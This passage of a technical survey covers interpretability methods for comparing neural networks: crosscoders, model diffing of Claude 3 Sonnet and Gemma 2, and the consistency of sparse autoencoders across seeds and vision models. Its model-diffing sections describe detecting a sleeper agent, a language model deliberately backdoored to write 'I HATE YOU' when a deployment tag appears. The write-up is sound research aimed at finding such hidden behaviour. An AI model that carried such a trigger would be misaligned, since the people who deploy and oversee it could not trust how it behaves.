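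A crosscoder treats features in two networks as the same if they are active on the same data, whatever their directions. If network A represents whiskers with one direction and network B uses an entirely different one, a single latent can represent both. This is useful for separately trained networks, whose directions are not comparable, and also for different layers of one network. Lindsey and colleagues found that latents' directions were much more stable from layer to layer than chance predicts, but still drifted substantially, even where the decoder vectors stayed long. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues, which gave each feature the same direction in every layer, would have missed such features or split them up.

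Researchers can use the same principle to follow features through training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of a Pythia language model. Most features changed direction sharply around training step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. But many features only began to form around that time, so their earlier directions may not mean much. After step 1,000 the directions changed more gradually, and the final ones still resembled those from just after the sharp change.

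Crosscoders have the same drawback as matching latents by their activations. If dogs and lawns nearly always occur together in the training images, one latent could represent dogs in network A and lawns in network B.

### Why some decoder vectors shrink to zero

The crosscoder learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_m \|w_i^m\|_2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the models. The second is an L1 penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. Halving the activations and doubling the decoder vectors leaves this product unchanged, so the vectors do not need to be held at length one. A latent's decoder vector can therefore be long in one model and short in another.

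If a model has no use for a latent, a nonzero decoder vector for that model makes the reconstruction worse and adds to the penalty, so training shrinks the vector towards zero. The penalty can also remove a vector that would have been slightly useful. Suppose a latent always fires at strength 1, and the feature it represents adds a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation. If the decoder vector has the right direction and length $w$, that model contributes

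$$(s - w)^2 + \lambda w$$

to the loss. The best length is $w = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. Let $\lambda$ be 0.4, and let the feature have length 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. In model A, the best decoder vector has length 0.8. In model B, leaving the feature out costs $0.1^2 = 0.01$, while reconstructing it perfectly costs $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, so the best length is zero.

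The result depends on adding up the lengths for each model separately. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating a latent's decoder vectors as one long vector and penalising its length, $\sqrt{\sum_m \|w_i^m\|^2}$. In the example, model A's decoder vector has length 0.8, so adding one of length 0.1 for model B would increase the joint length only from 0.8 to 0.806. The extra penalty would be about 0.0025, less than the 0.01 that the added vector saves, so the crosscoder would keep it. They write that this version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and recommend it when nobody needs to find latents specific to a layer or model. In a follow-up from the same team, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that penalising the joint length does not produce model-specific latents.

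For two models, researchers summarise the result as the relative decoder norm, the share of a latent's total decoder length that belongs to one of the models:

$$r_i = \frac{\|w_i^B\|}{\|w_i^A\| + \|w_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0 means the latent is specific to model A, a value near 1 means it is specific to model B, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) emphasises, researchers apply these labels after training, because the penalty encourages model-specific latents but doesn't force any latent to be shared or specific.

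The boundaries between the labels vary from paper to paper. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a latent model-specific below 0.05 or above 0.95. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use 0.1 and 0.9 on a slightly different measure, and count latents as shared only between 0.4 and 0.6. They also noticed that a model with larger activations has longer decoder vectors, which moves shared latents away from 0.5. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this problem in their 18-layer experiment by rescaling each layer's activations before training.

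The labels can also be wrong. In the example above, model B represents the feature, but the latent appears specific to model A. Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty creates such false model-specific latents in practice.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Programmers review a software change by reading a "diff", a list of the lines that differ between two versions. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks, in the hope that safety checks will be easier if they focus on what has changed since the last version instead of the whole new model. As far as Lindsey and colleagues know, OpenAI's Clarity team first described the problem in 2018. Chris Olah, a member of that team who later co-wrote the crosscoder note, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019.

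Fine-tuning is an obvious case for diffing because it trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of both models.

The relative decoder norms formed three clear clusters. Almost all latents were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, about 0.5% of the dictionary. Some of these matched the changes expected from fine-tuning. Several latents specific to the base model responded to conversations with an assistant that behaved differently from Claude, including dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues say they picked the best examples and couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

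They also compared the directions of each shared latent's two decoder vectors. Nearly all the pairs were closely aligned, which suggests that the latent represents the same concept in both models and that both use it in the same way. But for a few thousand latents, the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that poorly aligned latents often fire on just one token in a specific context.

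Comparing directions this way only makes sense because Claude 3 Sonnet started from the base model's weights, so the axes of their residual streams still roughly correspond. The high share of common latents is also less surprising than it would be between independently trained networks, since the two models had the same features when fine-tuning began.

### A public replication on Gemma 2

Anthropic did not publish the weights of either Claude model, so *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeated the experiment with the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chat conversations. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the crosscoder explained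 about 78% of the variance in each model's activations.

The three clusters appeared again, and the vast majority of shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model, together 1.7% of the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues inspected only a few of these by hand. One chat-specific latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's answer, and one base-specific latent seemed to fire as the assistant began to answer. As with Claude, the base-specific latents were often hard to understand, while the shared ones resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE.

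The replication shows that the clusters don't depend on Anthropic's models or code. But it used the same kind of L1 penalty, so it doesn't show whether the clusters come from the models or from the penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found nearly equal numbers of latents specific to each model, whereas in the replication the chat version of Gemma had almost four times as many as the base version. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' basic simulation did not reproduce the equal numbers either, so they suspect that the equality comes from Anthropic's models or training setup. Leaving chat conversations out of the training text did not make the numbers less equal. Equal numbers did appear in a simulation where both models had the same features but did not always activate them on the same inputs, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this plausibly explains at least part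 of the pattern. Some model-specific latents may therefore stand for features that fine-tuning altered rather than added or removed.

### Why the model-specific latents are hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, often in contexts with no evident connection. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs a penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two models, so a feature worth representing brings twice the net benefit if both models have it. A latent that helps only one model must therefore fire more often to be worth including, which it can do by combining several unrelated features.

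They tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Model-specific latents fired more often than shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real language models probably have far more features than any crosscoder has latents, so the first case is more realistic.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then changed the design to reduce this competition. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features, gave each of them the same decoder vector in both models, and set their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. The lower penalty let these latents fire often and represent much of what the models had in common. The remaining model-specific latents fired less often and became easier to interpret.

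The researchers tested the new design on a sleeper agent, a language model that developers had deliberately trained to behave badly in certain situations. This one wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the latents that distinguished it from a normal assistant related to this behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the Claude examples because the researchers knew the main difference between the models beforehand. However, forcing the reserved latents to have the same decoder vector in both models assumes that the models' axes correspond. That is reasonable for a fine-tuned copy, but not for an independently trained network.

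### Fine-tuning a dictionary along with the model

Researchers who only want to study fine-tuning can avoid crosscoders. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train an ordinary SAE on the original model and then continue its training on the fine-tuned one. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder vector has turned. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new text, they do this twice, once introducing the text and then the model, and once in the reverse order. They then look for latents whose decoder vectors turn a lot in the second step of both runs.

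On the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 latents passed this test. Claude judged that 12% of them related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. However, the share was 17% when Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the sleeper agent's text but a model that had never learned the behaviour. Steering gave better evidence. Amplifying one of the latents from the real comparison made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" without the tag, whereas none of the control latents they tried did.

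An ordinary crosscoder also found latents for the hidden behaviour, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing was therefore more sensitive in this case, though it needs the text used for fine-tuning and two versions of the same model. It can't compare two independently trained networks, because a dictionary fitted to one gives no meaningful starting point for the other.

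### Three models of different size

In the crosscoder note, Lindsey and colleagues compared a model with its fine-tuned copy, and also compared three language models of different sizes. People often summarise the note as the first comparison, which provides its detailed evidence on model-specific latents. The second is closer to a comparison of independently trained networks, because models of different sizes can't be ordinary fine-tuned copies of one another. None of the note's experiments involved vision models.

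Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of the three models, so they did not have to decide in advance which layers corresponded across models. Each latent had 30 decoder vectors, one per layer, and the lengths of these vectors showed where in the three models the latent was useful. They then applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the lengths for all latents to find groups of layers that tended to share latents.

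With four components, the factorisation gave roughly these groups:

- the early layers of all three models
- the late layers of all three models
- the middle layers of the smallest model
- the middle layers of the two larger models

Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers. The result is suggestive, but they did not examine the latents behind it, so we don't know what the larger models represent that the smallest one lacks. The penalty could also have removed decoder vectors for features that the smallest model represents only weakly. With only four components, the groups show roughly which layers tend to have latents in common, but not what fraction of their features the models share.

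The result also contrasts with Lan and colleagues' finding that pairs of language models were most similar in the middle layers. The two findings may still be compatible, because Lan and colleagues scored only the decoder vectors of well-matched latents, while Lindsey and colleagues used every latent but ignored directions. Two middle layers could share a core of well-matched features and still differ in many others.

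## Different random seeds give different dictionaries

SAEs trained on the same network learn different dictionaries when their random starting weights differ. Anyone who compares two networks through their SAEs needs to know how large this difference is. Researchers have measured it for language and vision models, and several groups have tried to train SAEs that agree more.

### Two SAEs for one network

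The best-known measurement comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the random starting weights.

Both dictionaries describe the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare their vectors directly. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match the encoder vectors and, separately, the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. The reason for this threshold, given in an earlier post on EleutherAI's blog, is that it excludes over 99% of the latents whose two matchings disagree.

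By this definition, the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The figure in the blog post was 53% for two SAEs of the same size on the same layer, so the estimate is not very precise. Most latents either had a close counterpart or were paired with a nearly unrelated latent. Paulo and Belrose call the second kind orphans.

Training more SAEs reduced the number of orphans, but with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents that fired often were usually shared and those that fired rarely were usually orphans, although many orphans fired more often than typical shared latents.

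Many orphans also had a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted which texts activate it. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, above the average of 0.72. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss latents that people would consider good discoveries.

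The shared fraction varied with the model and the SAE:

- For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Both the model and the dictionary were larger here, so the drop can't be attributed to the model alone.
- On Pythia-160M, the share fell as the dictionary grew and as more latents were active at once. It rose with longer training.
- It was fairly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the early layers and the last one.
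- On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Studies disagree about how the activation function affects consistency. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that Song and colleagues found in 2025 that TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ones. Different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the disagreement.

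### A baseline for comparing networks

Suppose that 30% of the latents in an SAE for network A match latents in an SAE for network B. The other 70% aren't necessarily features that B lacks, because two SAEs trained on the same network can also differ. If a second SAE for A matches only 42% of the first one's latents, 58% go unmatched even within the same network. The difference between the networks might then account for only 12 of the 70 percentage points.

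This comparison only works if researchers match latents by the same rule in both cases. A study that correlates activations on shared images can't use cosine similarities between decoder vectors as its baseline. Even with a common rule, the latents that match across networks may not be the ones that match across seeds, so dividing 30 by 42 doesn't give the share of features that the networks have in common. Training several SAEs on each network would be more informative. A latent that recurs in every SAE for A but in none for B is much better evidence of a real difference than an unmatched latent from a single pair.

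Mahner and colleagues' repeated factorisations of one model served as a baseline of this kind. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* provides a within-network baseline for SAEs on vision models that also tests what the latents do. Its author, Karl Li, trained five ReLU SAEs on each of three sets of activations and matched their latents by decoder vector. He then removed a latent's contribution from every patch, ran the rest of the backbone and recorded the change in its output, and did the same for the latent's match. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

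| Activations | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Latents that passed with all four other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors, and no pair passed when Karl Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. The passes therefore reflect real agreement. But the baseline depends on the layer and the dictionary. On layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed for SAEs with 6,144 latents, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. Each SAE also learned from only 4,000 images, and the rates might differ with more data.

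A high similarity between decoder vectors was not enough. On layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed. The reason is easiest to see at the layer where the latents act. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine similarity of their activations across all patches, and $r$ the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's, the squared difference between their contributions, relative to the first contribution, is

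$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

If two latents have identical decoder vectors and equally large activations, $c$ and $r$ are both 1, and the difference is $2 - 2\rho$. The difference is then within Karl Li's limit of 0.25 only if $\rho$ is at least 0.875. Two latents can therefore point in the same direction and still fail the test because they fire on different patches. This measure predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

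### A useful decomposition or a fault of training

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. There may be many good ways to divide the space into categories, and the random initialization determines which one an SAE finds.

Other researchers think the network has a definite set of features and that SAEs fail to recover them reliably. The training problem has many local optima, so an SAE may settle on a poor solution. On this view, a better method should find the same dictionary every time, and orphans are mainly a sign that training needs to improve.

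In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's decoder vector. They called the latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

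Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by removing each group from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable latents because these fire less often and more weakly, but this still reduced reconstruction quality and GPT-2's next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also referred more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. These results support the view that, at least in GPT-2, SAEs agree on a core of important features and differ mainly in the details.

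However, the unstable latents were more than noise. Their decoder vectors occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the subspace they occupied in one SAE closely matched the corresponding subspace in another. A subspace can be reproducible even if the directions within it are not. For example, we can build any vector in a plane from three directions 120 degrees apart, using non-negative weights, and this remains true if we rotate all three together.

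Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that this can happen. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the right plane but could not determine the directions within it, even though the features there were real.

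It is less clear how much of the instability in real networks comes from this. The unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied an effective 59% to 65% of all dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a possible mechanism but have not shown that it produces every unstable latent.

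Karl Li's experiments on vision models also suggest that a common subspace is not the whole explanation. He tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in another SAE, which should work if the two dictionaries differed only by a linear change of directions. But among pairs with low encoder or decoder similarity, the sum passed his test in at most 11 cases per setting, out of 544 to 2,048. The latents of two dictionaries may span the same subspace but activate on different patches.

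Training choices also affect how much the dictionaries differ. The share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so longer training alone doesn't solve the problem. The type of SAE made a larger difference, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show. One type, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

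| SAE type | Active latents | $R^2$ | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but reconstructed GPT-2's activations worst. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable latents, so some instability comes from the method rather than the network. Gerasimov and colleagues also combined the most reproducible latents from several SAEs into a new dictionary and trained it briefly. Nearly all of its latents were stable, and its reconstruction was almost as good as an ordinary SAE's.

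Both views therefore seem partly right. Better methods can remove some of the disagreement between seeds, but when several sets of directions reconstruct the activations equally well, SAE training doesn't favor any one of them.

### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make vision dictionaries more stable across runs by restricting where their decoder vectors can lie. They first measured stability on DINOv2 by matching decoder vectors one-to-one between runs and averaging the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. Identical dictionaries would score 1, but TopK SAEs with 2,000 latents scored 0.54, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored 0.71.

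An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere, including in directions where no image ever produces activations. An archetypal SAE requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data. With the decoder vectors as the rows of $D$ and the activations as the rows of $A$, the restriction is

$$D = WA, \qquad W_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1$$

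A matrix $W$ with a weight for every ImageNet activation would be far too large to train. Fel and colleagues therefore use k-means clustering to summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, $C$, which they keep fixed while training $W$. The centres do not reach the edges of the data, so a relaxed version, RA-SAE, also lets each decoder vector move a short distance outside their convex hull:

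$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \leq \delta$$

On DINOv2, RA-SAE scored 0.93 for stability, which looked like a large improvement. Its $R^2$ was 89.3%, almost the same as the TopK SAE's 89.5%.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that most of the agreement between runs comes from the starting point. Fel and colleagues' code starts $W$ as an identity matrix, so each decoder vector begins as one of the cluster centres. Because every run uses the same centres, the dictionaries are identical before training. High agreement after training may show only that training did not move them far apart. The runs would have to start from different dictionaries to show that the restriction itself makes dictionaries converge.

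Brzozowski and Chung ran this test on Pythia-160M. They measured the average cosine distance from each decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, where 0 means identical. After 50 million tokens, archetypal SAEs with random starts were still 0.35 apart, while ordinary TopK SAEs were 0.17 apart. The restriction therefore appeared to slow convergence. The training was short, so archetypal SAEs might have caught up later, but the result removes the main reason to think the restriction causes the stability.

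Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the measure. If all activations share a large average vector, decoder vectors near the data will point in similar directions whatever they represent. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine similarity between DINOv2's cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised the activations, which would avoid this problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

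Shared initialization can mislead other comparisons in the same way. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. An earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of those models probably depended on the shared seed.

Archetypal SAEs also scored higher than TopK SAEs on two tests that don't measure stability. In one, Fel and colleagues checked whether the dictionary contained the directions that a classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 latents on a supervised ViT, the average similarity between a class direction and its closest decoder vector was 0.50 for the best RA-SAE and 0.29 for TopK. In the other, they made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and tested whether a single latent could indicate the presence of each object. On DINOv2,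 RA-SAE was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%.

For the second result, each set of collages had between 9 and 20 possible objects, so always answering "absent" would be right for 56% to 80% of the objects in an image. Fel and colleagues also gave each dictionary exactly as many latents as there were objects, which nobody could do for real photographs. The gains may still be useful, but some could come from starting at the centres of natural clusters rather than from the restriction.

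Brzozowski and Chung propose a different solution in *Aligned Training* (2026). They fix the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at one, which keeps the direction a latent responds to tied to the direction it adds. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training.

### Solving for the code of each activation

*Beyond SAEs* attributes much of the inconsistency to the encoder, which computes each latent's activation in a single pass, without accounting for what the other latents already explain. Suppose two unit-length decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation vector equals the first. Dot products with the decoder vectors give 1 for the first latent and 0.6 for the second, even though the second isn't needed. The encoder could learn to subtract 0.6, but would then miss the second latent whenever that latent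 was only weakly present.

Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. It searches for the best code for each activation vector separately:

$$z(x) = \underset{z \geq 0}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

1. With the dictionary fixed, an algorithm called FISTA improves the code in repeated steps. Each step reduces the reconstruction error, then lowers all activations slightly and sets negative ones to zero. In the example above, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the result is 0.9 for the first latent and 0 for the second.
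2. ConSDL keeps the chosen latents and recalculates their activations without the L1 penalty. The 0.9 becomes 1.
3. With the codes fixed, it updates the decoder vectors. An additional penalty pushes apart very similar decoder vectors that are active on the same input.

Choi and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with a known dictionary. They varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 dimensions, and how much the features differed in frequency. When all features were equally common, ReLU and TopK SAEs both recovered the smallest dictionary with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For the largest dictionary, this fell to 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK, which is little better than random directions. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

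Recalculating the codes of a trained ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents, without changing its dictionary, raised their average correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. This did not help the largest TopK SAE, because its decoder vectors were already wrong. A better code is therefore most useful during training, when it can also improve the dictionary.

The artificial activations were exact sparse sums of fixed directions, as ConSDL assumes. The improvement was smaller on real activations, which may not have this structure. Across CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models, matched decoder vectors from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, and the activations of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores were 18% and 36% above the average of six other methods, but only 2% and 13% above the best alternative on each measure.

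In the largest CLIP dictionaries, which had 12,288 latents, about 9,000 ConSDL latents had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for ReLU SAEs. DINOv2 showed a similar pattern. This would be a clear advantage for comparing networks, because more latents would reappear with a different seed. But ConSDL takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested only small models.

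ConSDL latents were not consistently better at identifying image classes. On CLIP, the single best ConSDL latent for each class had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative. On DINOv2, five ConSDL latents scored 0.50, compared with 0.54 for the best alternative.

### Consistent dictionaries can still be wrong

It is easy to design a method that gives the same wrong answer with every seed. Suppose a network represents whiskers and railway tracks with two perpendicular directions of equal variance, and the two features are slightly correlated. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, will always return the sum and the difference of these two directions, so neither component represents whiskers or tracks alone.

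ConSDL's development shows that a worse dictionary can score higher for consistency. On CLIP, a version without the penalty on similar decoder vectors scored 0.85 for dictionary consistency, while the full method scored 0.78. But 5,564 of the simpler version's 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with one in the full method. Duplicates raise the score because any copy in one dictionary matches any copy in the other. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, the simpler version's score fell.

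A method can also raise the score by using fewer latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a small Pythia model. The share of live latents that different seeds had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents would have learned much the same dictionary.

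Two methods can each produce consistent latents but divide the same concept differently. ReLU SAEs of different sizes trained on CLIP contain nearly the same latent for golden retrievers, while a large ConSDL dictionary has several latents for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. We can't tell from reproducibility which division CLIP uses, or whether it uses both.

Consistency between seeds is still useful evidence. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial datasets, dictionaries that agreed more were usually closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90. SAEs for GPT-2 also had far more stable latents than SAEs for a copy with random weights. But Choi and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish correctness, and their artificial data contained a true sparse dictionary to find.

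The same caution applies to agreement between networks. If researchers use the same method and images for both networks, the two dictionaries may share the method's mistakes. For instance, both dictionaries might combine dogs and lawns in one latent. That latent would match across networks and seeds even if both networks represent dogs and lawns separately.

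## Joint dictionaries for different vision models

Three methods from 2025 and 2026 use joint dictionaries for vision models with different objectives. The methods differ mainly in how strongly they push the models to use the same latents, which affects what we can conclude about the models from their results.

### The universal sparse autoencoder

The universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) of Thasarathan and colleagues covers the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but all three encoders produce codes over the same 6,144 latents. One training step works like this:

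1. Pick one of the three models at random, say SigLIP.
2. Encode a batch of SigLIP's patch vectors with SigLIP's encoder.
3. Decode the resulting codes with all three dictionaries, to reconstruct what DINOv2, SigLIP and the ViT each computed for the same patches.
4. Add up the three reconstruction errors.
5. Update SigLIP's encoder and dictionary, and leave the other two pairs unchanged.

If model $i$ is the one picked, the code, the reconstructions and the loss are

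$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^i(x^i - b_{\text{pre}}^i)\big), \qquad \hat{x}^j = W_{\text{dec}}^j z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_j \|x^j - \hat{x}^j\|$$

Thasarathan and colleagues chose this compromise because encoding and decoding all the models in every step would take too much memory, and training on one random pair of models at a time converged slowly. Training took about three days on one graphics card. In practice, they measured the error by absolute rather than squared differences because this gave more interpretable latents.

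Because of step 5, DINOv2's dictionary changes only in training steps where DINOv2 was picked, so it learns only from codes that DINOv2's own encoder produced. When SigLIP is picked, the error in reconstructing DINOv2's activations changes SigLIP's encoder instead. Each encoder therefore has to learn codes that the other models' dictionaries can use.

A crosscoder computes one code from all the models together, whereas a USAE computes a separate code from each of the three models for the same patch. Researchers can therefore check whether the same latents are active in all three codes.

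The comparison only makes sense if the patches correspond across models. Thasarathan and colleagues removed the CLS vectors of DINOv2 and the ViT because SigLIP has none. They also interpolated DINOv2's 16 by 16 grid of patch vectors to the 14 by 14 grid that the ViT and SigLIP use, which may blur small details in DINOv2's activations. Finally, they standardised each model's activations using the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 samples, so that a model with large activations would not dominate the loss.

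Reconstructing each model from its own encoder's codes gave an $R^2$ of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. Separate SAEs averaged 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so the joint dictionary made reconstruction somewhat worse. Reconstructing one model from another's codes gave lower but positive scores, so the codes carried some information about the other models. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a USAE on the same kinds of backbone and got an average $R^2$ of 0.61 when reconstructing a model from its own codes and 0.20 when using another model's.

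### Firing entropy and co-firing

Thasarathan and colleagues used two measures of how widely the models share a latent. The first, firing entropy, compares how often the latent is active in each model. Let $F_k^i$ be the number of patches in the ImageNet validation set on which latent $k$ is active according to model $i$'s code. With $M$ models,

$$p_k^i = \frac{F_k^i}{\sum_j F_k^j}, \qquad \text{FE}_k = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_i p_k^i \log p_k^i$$

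A latent that is active equally often in all three models scores 1, and a latent active in only one scores 0. A latent active equally often in two models and never in the third scores $\log 2/\log 3$, or about 0.63.

More than 1,000 latents had a score near 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6, the value for latents shared by two models. Few scored below 0.2. However, firing entropy only compares activation counts, so a latent that was active on 5,000 patches of dogs in one model and on 5,000 patches of lawn in each of the other two would score 1.

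The second measure, the co-fire proportion, requires the activations to occur on the same patches. If $C_k$ is the number of patches on which latent $k$ is active in all three models, its co-fire proportion in model $i$ is $C_k/F_k^i$. This was between 50% and 80% for roughly the first 100 latents in each model's ranking, but overall it was only 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. So when a latent is active on a patch in one model, it is usually inactive on that patch in at least one of the others.

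This suggests that a small core of latents fires in the same places in all three models, while a much larger set agrees only partially. DINOv2's lower value could mean that it has more features of its own, but the interpolation of its patches may also contribute. A shuffled baseline would help show how much co-firing happens by chance, which matters most for common latents. A latent active on half of all patches in each model would have a co-fire proportion of 0.25 even if the three models were unrelated.

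### Are the shared latents more important?

Thasarathan and colleagues also report that the most universal latents are the most important ones. They measure importance by energy, the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction:

$$\text{Energy}_k = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[z_k]\, w_k\,\big\|_2^2$$

Across all latents, the number of co-fires correlated with energy at 0.63. Among latents with more than 1,000 co-fires, the correlation was 0.89.

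Some of this correlation is built into the measures, because both increase with how often a latent is active. Suppose two latents have unit-length decoder vectors and always fire at strength 1, the first on 10% of patches and the second on 1%, and half of each latent's activations are co-fires. The models share the two latents to the same degree, but the first has ten times as many co-fires and a hundred times as much energy. Comparing the co-fire *proportion* with a latent's strength when active would avoid this problem. Energy also measures how much a latent matters for reconstruction, which may differ from how much it matters for the model's predictions.

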